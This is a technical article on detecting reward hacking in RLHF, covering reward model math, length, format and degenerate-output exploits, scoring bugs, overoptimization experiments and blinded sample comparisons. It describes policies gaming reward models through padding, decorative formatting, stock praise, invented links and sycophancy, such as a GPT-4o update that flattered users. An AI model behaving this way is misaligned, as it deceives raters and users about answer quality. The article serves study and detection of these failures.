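# Detecting reward hacking in RLHF: length, format and degenerate outputs

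## The symptom and the explanations to tell apart

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to raise the score the second model gives its answers. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. Developers now combine it with other kinds of training, but most language model development still uses these scoring models for supervision, according to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of their failures.

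Sometimes the reward score keeps rising while people rate the answers worse. This is usually called reward hacking when the language model has found ways to score well that people do not value. These can include longer answers, decorative formatting or degenerate text. But a fault in the scoring code or a change of raters can produce the same pattern, and a penalty on long answers will not fix either.

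### How the score comes about

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a developer trains a pretrained model to imitate good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. In the second step, raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model to these choices. In the third, the model being trained, called the policy, answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The SFT model remains in use as the baseline against which raters compare the policy's answers.

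The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. To connect such numbers with people's choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Under this formula, equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer 73% and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's choice. This loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two.

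The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. A reward of 0.90 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the baseline's score. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit, so average rewards are comparable only over the same set of prompts.

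In the third step the policy, written π, trains to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer and π_ref is the starting model, usually the SFT model. The second term is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. In practice the training code samples an answer, computes its log-probability under both models, and takes the difference. If an answer has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −55 under the SFT model, the difference is 15, and with β at 0.02 it costs 0.30 of reward.

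This penalty is large when the policy favors text that the SFT model would rarely write, such as gibberish. It is much smaller for one more fluent paragraph or a bulleted list, because the SFT model writes these readily. The penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model, but it does little to prevent bad answers that are also close to what the SFT model writes.

Three algorithms come up often. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of answers that score higher than a learned model, the critic, predicted, and it limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic and instead compares each answer with others sampled for the same prompt. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes GRPO as a critic-free way to cut training cost. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy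 directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

### Why the score can part from human judgment

A reward model learns from a finite set of answers, most of which came from earlier models. Suppose those answers ran from 50 to 300 words and raters usually preferred the longer of two because the short ones left things out. A reward model can fit these choices well by learning that longer is better. Training then pushes the policy toward 600-word answers, which score higher still. No rater compared answers of that length, so their score is an extrapolation that nothing in the preference data corrects.

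Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between what developers want and what the learned reward measures the proxy gap. Early in training, they argue, a high reward goes together with real quality. Strong optimization then moves the policy toward kinds of answers that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score. They add that even familiar kinds of answers can receive the same score when they are very different, because the reward model compresses accuracy, tone, safety and much else into one number. If one of those answers is easier to produce, the policy will tend to learn it.

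Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher reward model score still means better answers. Experiments that track both the score and answer quality have measured quality rising and later falling. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy has become better at earning reward on new prompts as well as old ones. Rising reward on held-out prompts therefore rules out overfitting, but it doesn't show whether the policy is overoptimized.

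Lambert considers some overoptimization unavoidable with a learned reward. A particular failure may occur because the reward model cannot represent the preferences, because it fitted its data badly, or because policy training went wrong. Lambert treats the link between these errors and particular symptoms as an open research question.

### Three families of exploit

An exploit is a feature of answers that raises the reward model score without making the answers better. For example, the SFT model, asked how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, might answer, "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." The answers below are invented.

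A length exploit gains reward by writing more without adding useful content:

> Timing is important when boiling an egg, because the time affects how the egg turns out.  
> For a firm yolk, ten minutes is a good time, since a firm yolk takes about ten minutes.

The condition about useful content matters because people often do prefer longer answers. Lambert cites Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model trained with PPO. Its answers grew longer, and it rose ten places in Arena, a platform where users compare answers from anonymous models. Growth in length is a reason to look for an exploit, but it may also reflect what the raters wanted.

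A format exploit gains reward through presentation, such as bold text, lists, emojis or stock phrases:

> **Great question!** 🥚 Here is your **complete guide**:  
> - **Time:** ten minutes ✅ - **Result:** a **firm** yolk ✅

Stock phrases can also be added to almost any answer. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used GPT-4o to look for such patterns in policies trained on preferences. Llama models showed a mild form, opening with "Certainly" and ending with an offer of additional information. The smallest Qwen model began nearly every response with "Unfortunately", continued with "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then changed direction with "However". Many of these responses were truthful. The study concludes that the Qwen model had learned a style that earned high reward whatever the content. This is plausible, but GPT-4o's description of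 the patterns cannot show what the reward model was responding to.

Degenerate output is text that has broken down as an answer. It includes loops, gibberish, stray foreign tokens, answers that never end, and one answer for every prompt:

> Ten minutes minutes the egg is the egg is the egg is  
> the egg 完成 is the egg is the egg is the egg is the

Such text can earn reward. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because accidents of reward model training gave those tokens a high score. It can also appear without earning any reward. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a very large model against automatic checks instead of a reward model, reports endless garbled text after the answer when the rule on output format was loose. The garbled text accumulated because the rule did not penalize it, and length rose quickly while the reward stayed flat. This is degenerate output without an exploit,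 but a developer who looked only at a plot of answer length might well have mistaken it for a length exploit.

The families also overlap in ordinary cases. A bulleted list usually has more words than the sentence it replaces, so a reward gain from lists will also show up as a correlation between reward and length.

### Explanations that are not exploits

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a short protocol for when reward rises and quality declines. It recommends plotting answer length, checking KL divergence and the variety of phrases, reading the 20 highest-scoring answers, and measuring a win rate against the SFT model. These are sensible first steps, but the guide then treats steadily growing length as a length exploit, and a flat or falling win rate alongside a rising reward as a confirmed exploit. Several other causes fit those observations equally well.

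The raters are one possible explanation. Careless rating adds random noise, which has a limited effect. If raters reverse a fifth of their choices at random, a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%, and such noise never moves the rate past 50%. A systematic shortcut or a change of standard can have a much larger effect. OpenAI described labelers in its early summarization work who worked quickly and followed a simple rule, choosing a summary if it copied from the text. The researchers, however, judged the reference summaries to be accurate and better at conveying the overall message. If more careful labelers had taken over halfway through such a project, the ratings could have dropped with no change in the policy.

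Changed prompts can mislead in a similar way. A harder or more technical set may lower the win rate, and the mean reward may move for reasons unrelated to the answers. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of how reward models compare answers across prompts, estimated that differences between prompts account for 53% of the variation in reward for one widely used reward model and 45% for another. If the prompt mix drifts during training, the mean reward can therefore rise even if the answers to any given prompt stay the same.

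Another possible explanation is a scoring bug, and the easiest one to overlook is the wrong chat template. A chat template marks the start and end of each message with special tokens, and a reward model learns to score text in one such format. The usual design reads the score from the model's internal state at the last token, so the end of the text is especially important. *Poolwise* tested this on Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, using a margin that compares answers under their own prompts with answers under random ones. Removing the start marker left the margin at 3.16, while removing the end marker cut it to 0.51. Without the end marker, the model lost most of its ability to tell a fitting answer from a misplaced one, but the code would still have returned a plausible score for every answer.

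*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found a similar sensitivity. On a test of utilitarian judgment, five reward models scored between 0.417 and 0.585 under one template and between 0.693 and 0.787 under another. The first template was far from ordinary chat data, so this change is more severe than most coding mistakes would cause. Still, it shows that the template alone can determine whether a reward model looks competent.

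Truncation is a related fault. If the code cuts answers off at 500 tokens before scoring, the reward model never receives the rest, but raters read the whole answer. The policy can then ramble after token 500 without lowering its reward. Truncation also removes the end marker, which has the consequences just described.

The sign of the reward can also be wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF, reports a code change that reversed it. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language while it optimized for the worst possible rating. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and the model soon produced nothing else, even from innocent prompts. Fluent text therefore doesn't prove that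 the scoring code works. If the reversal happens before the code logs the reward, the logged reward rises as it would in a normal run, and only rescoring saved answers with the original reward model will expose the fault.

Lambert suggests detecting setups that are broken more generally by watching benchmark scores that post-training seldom changes, such as those on tests of general knowledge. A drop of 10 to 20 points on these often means something in the training job is badly wrong.

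The last alternative explanation is that the optimizer itself makes answers longer, even if the reward model's scores don't depend on length. Verma describes one such bias, which comes from how the loss is added up over tokens.

### Two questions that need separate answers

The feature that raised the reward may not be what lowered the ratings, though diagnoses often treat the two as the same. Even if the reward model scores a feature highly and the policy now uses it constantly, raters may be unhappy about something else. Suppose that bold text accounts for much of a reward gain but raters don't care about it, and that the ratings fell because the policy also began to make more factual mistakes. Removing the bold will then lower the reward and leave the ratings where they were.

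In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), surface features such as verbosity had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained reward models and −0.12 with human preferences. People's mild dislike of these features could contribute to a fall in ratings, but it can't be assumed to explain a large one. These correlations are averages over several features, though, and one feature may matter much more to raters in a particular run.

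A reward model may favor length in general even though the policy in a given run gains its reward from other features. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses separate diagnostics for a feature's influence on the fitted reward and its behavior during policy optimization. Blaming a length exploit for a fall in ratings requires evidence that the reward model scores longer answers higher, that this policy gained reward by writing longer answers, and that raters marked those answers down for their length.

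### An invented run

A hypothetical training run, with invented numbers, illustrates the tests. A developer starts from an SFT model, trains a policy against a reward model, and evaluates it on 500 prompts. The mean reward rises from 0.00 for the SFT model to 0.90 for the final policy. Raters also compare the policy's answers with the SFT model's. The human win rate is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the policy's answer, counting ties as half. It is 60% at a middle checkpoint and 42% at the end.

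By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.90 on a single prompt corresponds to a predicted preference of 71%. The average prediction over 500 prompts would probably be somewhat closer to 50%, because the lead varies from prompt to prompt, but it is very unlikely to be as low as 42%. Chance is also a poor explanation, because with 500 comparisons the margin of error on each win rate is about four percentage points, and the two win rates differ by 18.

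The middle checkpoint is evidence against some of the rival explanations. Random carelessness among raters could pull 60% down toward 50%, but it could not produce 42%. A sign error present from the start should have made the answers worse early on, but the policy was ahead of the SFT model halfway through. A bug introduced later, for example when the developer restarted the job with new code, is still possible.

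A wrong template is harder to dismiss. In the *Poolwise* measurement, the margin without the end marker was small but still positive, and such a weakened signal might improve a policy for a while before its errors outweighed the gains. New raters with a different standard, or any of the three exploits, could also explain the fall. An optimizer that favors length could have made the answers tiresome to read while the reward rose for some other reason. The developer should first check that the prompts, rating instructions and scoring code were the same at both checkpoints.

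## Experiments that track reward and human judgment together

The most direct evidence of overoptimization is a plot of two curves, the reward model score and a better measure of the quality of the same answers. The better measure may come from a group of raters, a larger reward model or a set of questions with known answers. Researchers plot both curves against KL divergence or training steps and look for the point where they separate.

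Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made an early plot of this kind in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They used PPO to train several policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty to vary the strength of optimization. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with ones the Reddit posters had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

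Each point on that plot is a separately trained policy. To draw a similar curve for a single run, a developer has to collect human ratings at several checkpoints. The problem also occurs when the reward is a fixed formula. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward.

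### A large reward model in place of raters

Drawing a smooth curve takes many human ratings, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, whose scores were correct by definition in this setup.

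They applied the optimization in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n needs no training, and its KL divergence follows from n alone: log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gold score followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

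$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here R is the gold score, set to zero for the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting model. The coefficients α and β are fitted to data. A larger α means the gold score rises more steeply at first, and a larger β means it stops rising at a smaller d. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

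Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance, so the decline is more gradual. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000, which is good evidence for the shape of the curve in their setting.

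A falling gold score is also more informative than one that merely lags behind the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for high noise, so each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of gold score. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues did see a fall, so they concluded that simple noise could not fully explain their results. They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

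Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. In effect, the penalty only stopped the run earlier. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, so it may not carry over to another run.

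KL divergence is also a poor scale for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning had a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and a policy's KL can rise without changing its proxy or gold score. Plotting gold score against proxy score instead made the two methods look much more alike. Developers therefore can't copy a safe KL value from a published curve.

The main weakness of the experiment is the gold model. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but not whether those labels match what people want. If the gold model had scored answers higher for being long, the experiment would have counted length as quality.

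### Testing with a held-out reward model

Most developers have no gold model, but they can train a second reward model on their own preference data. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. One, the training model, supplied the reward for the policy. The other, the held-out model, scored the same answers but did not influence training.

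Early in training, the scores from the training reward model and the held-out model agreed closely. After about 150,000 training samples, the held-out model began to give lower scores. The researchers repeated the test with models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that larger reward models were more robust. The test requires one additional reward model but no new ratings, so a developer can run it at every checkpoint.

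Comparing the training reward model with a held-out one does not reveal biases that both share. Suppose a policy's reward from the training model rises by 0.90, of which 0.20 reflects better answers, 0.50 comes from a shared bias toward length, and 0.20 comes from errors specific to the training model. Its reward from the held-out model would rise by 0.70. The gap of 0.20 exposes only the errors specific to the training model, and the 0.50 from length bias cannot be distinguished from the gain from better answers.

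The two reward models are likely to share errors, because both halves of the data contain choices by the same raters about answers from the same models. If raters usually chose the longer answer in one half, they probably did so in the other. The researchers call the test inconclusive for this reason. An accident of training, such as a high score for some rare token, is less likely to occur in both models, though it can if they started from the same pretrained weights. The test is therefore probably better at detecting gibberish than problems with length or formatting.

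Suppose the developer in the invented run had split the preference data in this way, and the held-out score rose from 0.00 to 0.70 while the training score rose to 0.90. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.70 predicts that raters will prefer the policy's answer about 67% of the time, but they preferred it 42% of the time. Most of the discrepancy is therefore common to both reward models, so the cause is more likely to be something both learned from the preference data than a quirk of one of them. A scoring bug that affects both models would give the same result.

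Human ratings remain necessary for this reason. The Anthropic researchers say the rigorous way to study the problem is to have crowdworkers make comparisons at several points in training. In their own runs, crowdworkers' ratings improved considerably but did not match the reward models' predictions.

### Two studies from 2026

If raters score the same items more than once, their ratings may give some warning before training begins. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start with a set of items that each have a proxy score and several human ratings. They then calculate how the average human rating would change if high-scoring items gradually received more weight. Each item's weight is proportional to exp(t·r), where r is its proxy score and t sets the strength of optimization. This is the reweighting that maximizes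 reward for a given KL divergence. For small shifts, with d again the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in human rating is approximately

$$\Delta(d) \approx A\,d + B\,d^2, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(J,r)}{\sigma_r}$$

where J is an item's human rating and σ_r is the standard deviation of the proxy scores. A is large when the proxy ranks items much as people do. B measures how the gain bends as optimization moves toward the highest-scoring items:

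$$B = \mathbb{E}[\bar J Z^2] - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathbb{E}[\bar J Z]\,\mathbb{E}[Z^3]$$

with J̄ the rating minus its average and Z the proxy score in standard deviations from its mean. The first term is positive when items at either extreme of the proxy scale are better than average, and the second corrects for lopsided proxy scores. A negative B means that the gain starts to level off. The forecast has the same form as the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues, but its coefficients come from ratings of existing items, without any optimization.

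Choi and colleagues estimated A and B on 30% of the items in four collections of rated texts and predicted the curve on the rest. Including B reduced the average error by 34%, 22% and 26% in three collections, and by 6% in the fourth, which could have been chance. The benefit depends heavily on how noisy the ratings are. On a set of news summaries, a second expert rating reduced the average error in B from 0.062 to 0.043. When the researchers added artificial noise to the ratings, the benefit of including B disappeared, at a lower noise level for crowd workers than for experts.

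The forecast covers only very gentle optimization. The researchers checked it up to a KL divergence of 0.10, which is less than the roughly 0.19 that comes from choosing the better of two answers. Their main tests reweighted existing texts and did not train a model. When they trained one with DPO, the gain was about half of what the ideal reweighting would give, as measured by a second reward model rather than by people. They state that this does not validate human-rated RLHF. The method may help a developer decide whether a reward model is worth optimizing, but it cannot predict the kind of fall seen in the invented run.

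Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used questions with known answers as the better judge. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward was a formula they wrote by hand, a weighted sum of the number of legal citations, the number of legal terms and the length in words. It did not depend on whether the answer was correct. No human preference model was involved, so the study shows reward hacking in reinforcement learning but not in RLHF proper. They measured accuracy on 84 held-out questions at three early checkpoints of a run of 476 steps:

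| Step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

Accuracy fell by a third while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01, so a low KL divergence does not guarantee that answers are still good. The value also depends on whether the code averages over tokens or sums over the whole answer. An average of 0.00725 per token, for example, adds up to about 1.5 over a 200-token answer, and only the total is comparable with the values of Gao and colleagues.

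The early decline was measured on only 84 questions. The policy got 42 right at step 15 and 28 at step 45. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 2 to 31 percentage points. There was also only one run, with one random seed. The evidence for a decline by the end of training is much stronger, because accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions fell from 0.500 before training to 0.072 after it.

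Even that collapse may reflect missing answers rather than worse legal reasoning. The instructions required a last line with the answer, but the share of responses that contained one fell from 90% to 11%. The responses had also grown to fill the 256-token limit, so many were probably cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk cannot distinguish this truncation from a learned tendency to avoid committing to an answer, and they suggest repeating the evaluation with a higher limit.

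They had also designed a score to detect answers that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended almost entirely on length, so it rose with the reward and approached its maximum. A second judge is of little use if it responds to the same features as the reward, and the held-out reward model has the same weakness.

### Confirming the symptom

Before looking for an exploit, a developer should make sure that the fall in human judgment is real. In the invented run, raters preferred the final policy in 42% of 500 comparisons. With one independent comparison per prompt, the 95% interval is

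$$0.42 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{500}} \approx 0.42 \pm 0.04$$

or about 38% to 46%. The whole interval lies below 50%, so the final policy really does lose to the SFT model on prompts like these, at least in the eyes of these raters. The fall from the middle checkpoint is 18 points, with an interval of about 12 to 24. Had the developer used only 100 prompts, the interval for the final policy would have run from about 32% to 52%, and a tie would still have been possible. Asking three raters about each of 100 prompts does not produce 300 independent comparisons, because some prompts favor one model whoever is judging. The calculation should then resample whole prompts.

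The ratings at the two checkpoints may also come from different people or different weeks. The simplest remedy is to rate answers from both checkpoints again in one batch, using the same raters and instructions, shuffling the answers and hiding which checkpoint produced each one. The developer should also rescore the same saved answers with a single version of the reward model code. If the 18-point fall disappears in the new batch, the policy did not cause it.

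Raters often disagree. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and that researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In the Anthropic study, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. If every comparison had a correct answer and both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about a quarter of the time. Mistakes at that rate move a measured win rate about halfway toward 50%, so detecting a preference takes about four times as many comparisons.

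Finding when the decline began requires ratings at more than two checkpoints. The 60% win rate in the middle of the invented run may be close to the peak or already well below it. Rating a few more checkpoints would narrow down when the decline began, and scores from a held-out reward model can help choose which ones to rate first.

Separate curves for different kinds of prompt also help. In an earlier stage of their project, the Anthropic researchers had policies that answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice to seek therapy or professional help. They compared the policy's scores with those of the answers in the preference data. On prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the policy scored near the top of that range, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while on ordinary requests for help it scored well within the range. They concluded that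 the policy was overoptimized for harmlessness and probably underoptimized for helpfulness, a difference that an average over all prompts would have hidden.

### Ratings that rise while answers get worse

Human win rates can also mislead. Raters may increasingly prefer answers that are getting worse, so that both curves rise and the plot doesn't show the decline. The Anthropic researchers told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only honest answers, but the crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have discovered with a single click. A policy trained on such choices can learn to invent links, and similar raters will then score it higher for them.

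Gao and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a robot hand trained on human feedback appeared to grasp a ball but did not. In both cases the raters judged what they could see, and the policy could improve the appearance without improving the result.

Flattery can have the same effect. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic, so it told users what they wanted to hear. In an example Lambert gives, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model responded with admiration. He explains that preference data can reinforce this behavior if it rewards supportiveness or confidence more than accuracy. If the raters used to measure the human win rate share that preference, the flattery will be recorded as an improvement.

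The best protection is a judge with better information than the ordinary rater. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their agreement with researchers, after labelers in the earlier project had favored copied text. For a chat model, a developer can give some of the prompts to specialists with time to check facts and open links, or include questions with known answers. If the ordinary win rate rises while the specialists' ratings or the accuracy falls, the ordinary raters' mistakes are contributing to the problem. In the invented run, the ordinary raters already dislike the final answers, so this danger applies more to the middle checkpoint, whose 60% win rate may include some answers that only looked better.

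### Why the curves do not identify the exploit

Different faults can produce the same pair of curves. Gao and colleagues give two examples involving length. In the first, a reward model extrapolates from training data in which longer answers really were better, so quality rises at first but stops rising once the answers are long enough. In the second, informative answers merely tend to be long, and the reward model rewards length itself. The researchers expect this second case to look much like ordinary noise on their plots. They had seen policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better, but that was in other experiments, and they identified the problem from the answers rather than the plots.

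Similarly, the plot for the 2020 summaries shows that labelers came to dislike them, but one has to read the samples to find out what was wrong. The study prints samples for a policy at a KL divergence of 250. For the invented run, the ratings establish that the final answers are worse than the SFT model's and that most or all of the decline came after the middle checkpoint, but padding, excessive formatting or broken text could each explain that decline.

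## Comparing samples with a baseline

Reading answers side by side is the quickest way to find out what changed during training, but the comparison needs a baseline. A developer who reads a few high-scoring answers from the final policy will probably find long ones, yet the SFT model may have written equally long answers to the same questions. The comparison should also make it hard for readers to find only what they already suspect.

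### Setting up the comparison

The developer starts by sampling new answers from three saved models: the SFT model, the checkpoint with the best human ratings and the current policy. All three answer the same prompts with the same system message, temperature and length limit. These settings should match those used to generate the answers that raters judged. Answers saved during training are a poor substitute because the training job may have used a higher temperature or a shorter length limit, and either can change the length of answers or produce broken text.

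Including the best-rated checkpoint in the comparison narrows the search for what lowered the win rate. In the invented run, a feature that was equally common at the middle and final checkpoints is a poor explanation for the drop between them, even if it never appeared in the SFT model's samples.

The developer then shuffles the three answers to each prompt and hides the model names and reward scores from the readers. Readers should first see the answers as the raters saw them, with bold text and lists rendered. They should then check the raw text, because rendering can hide stray symbols or hundreds of blank lines. They write down the differences before anyone reveals which model wrote which answer.

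Even with the names hidden, a reader may well recognize the final policy by its emojis after a dozen prompts. The developer can test for false impressions by mixing in decoys, sets in which all three answers come from the SFT model. If readers complain that one answer is padded about as often in the decoys as in the real sets, the complaints are weak evidence that training made answers more padded.

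Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated a comparison of this kind. They sampled answers from a model before and after a change such as fine-tuning, using the same prompts and decoding settings. A language model read about 20 pairs of answers and described a difference between them. A language-model judge then used the description to tell apart unlabeled answers to other prompts. Keeping the two sets of prompts separate prevented near-copies of an answer from appearing in both the description step and the test.

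Human readers can work the same way. In the invented run, the developer sets aside 200 of the 500 prompts for reading and keeps the other 300 for counting.

### Which pairs to read first

The best pairs to start with are those in which the reward model gives the new answer a much higher score and people prefer the old one. Suppose the 500 comparisons between the final policy and the SFT model came out as follows:

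| | People prefer final policy | Tie | People prefer SFT model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward model scores final policy higher | 160 | 32 | 208 |
| Reward model scores SFT model higher | 30 | 8 | 62 |

In 208 pairs, the reward model scored the final policy's response higher, but people preferred the SFT model's. The developer sorts these pairs by the size of the reward difference and reads those with the largest differences first. If the final policy's response scores 1.5 points higher, for example, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it an 82% chance of being preferred, so a human preference for the SFT response is fairly surprising.

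The 160 pairs in which people agreed with the reward model are a useful comparison for the 208 in which they didn't. If bulleted lists are equally common in both groups, they may have raised the reward, but they do little to explain why raters disliked so many answers. Padding that appears mainly in the 208 would be a more likely explanation.

Selecting pairs by disagreement also has drawbacks. Some of the 208 pairs are rating mistakes, and a second rating will catch many of them. A more serious problem is that the selection favors extremes. If a rare token gets a very high score, a handful of answers containing it will fill the top of the list even if they make up only 1% of the policy's output. Features that the reward model scores highly will be common among the selected answers almost by construction.

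A random sample corrects for this by showing how often each feature occurs in ordinary answers. In the invented run, the developer reads the 40 disagreement pairs with the largest reward differences and another 40 pairs drawn at random from the same 200 prompts. The developer uses the disagreement pairs to decide what to look for, then checks the random pairs to see whether it is common enough to matter.

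### From impressions to counts

Two readers may disagree about whether an answer is "padded", so to count a feature the developer needs a rule, such as "at least three lines begin with a bullet or a number" or "the first sentence praises the question". Code can apply the first rule to thousands of answers. The second may require people or a language model to work from a written definition, and the developer should check that different judges usually agree.

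*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggests several features to compare. The reward models and language model judges it tested preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. Their miscalibration rates, which measure divergence from human preferences, exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon. Vagueness is harder to count with code than structure or length, so a developer who counts only the easy features may miss it.

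Counting many features creates another problem. If the developer tests 40 features that did not change, about two will appear to have changed at the usual 5% significance level. Pope and colleagues controlled for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

All features up to that rank count as findings. With q at 0.05, at most about 5% of them should be false, on average.

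Suppose that 24 of the SFT model's 300 answers end with an offer of further help, compared with 40 of the final policy's. In 33 pairs only the final policy makes the offer, and in 17 only the SFT model does. A paired test uses just these 50 pairs and gives z = (33 − 17)/√50 ≈ 2.26, or a p-value of about 0.024. The developer would call this a real change if it were the only feature tested, but because it is one of 40, it counts only if at least 20 of the features pass.

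It also helps to decide in advance how large a change would matter. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training reasoning models, set its decision rules before the results were in, including one to stop a run if answers grew to more than twice the baseline length. The threshold is a matter of judgment, but choosing it beforehand prevents a developer from calling a 20% increase alarming only because it fits a theory.

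### What the reward model favors before training

If the final policy uses many more lists than the SFT model, the reward model may have given higher scores to answers with lists, but the optimizer or a bug could also be responsible. Best-of-n sampling from the SFT model helps separate these explanations. For each prompt, the developer compares the highest-scoring of 16 answers with another of the 16 chosen at random.

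Both answers come from the same model under the same settings, and no training has taken place. Any systematic difference between them must therefore come from the reward model's choice. The KL divergence of best-of-16 is about 1.8, so this is fairly gentle optimization. Counting features on the 300 reserved prompts in the invented run gives these results:

| Feature | SFT model | SFT model, best of 16 | Middle checkpoint | Final policy |
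|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average length in words | 180 | 205 | 235 | 330 |
| Contains a list | 22% | 31% | 38% | 71% |
| Opens by praising the question | 2% | 3% | 5% | 19% |
| Visibly broken text | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% |

Selection alone raised the share of answers with lists from 22% to 31% and added 25 words to the average answer. The reward model therefore favored lists and longer answers before training, or at least something that usually comes with them, such as more information.

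If the SFT model praises the question in 2% of its answers to every prompt, about 28% of prompts will have praise in at least one of 16 answers. The reward model chose an answer with praise on only 3% of prompts, close to the 2% expected from random choice. The rise to 19% during training therefore needs another explanation. Praise may earn a higher reward when combined with the policy's new style, or it may have spread for reasons unrelated to the reward.

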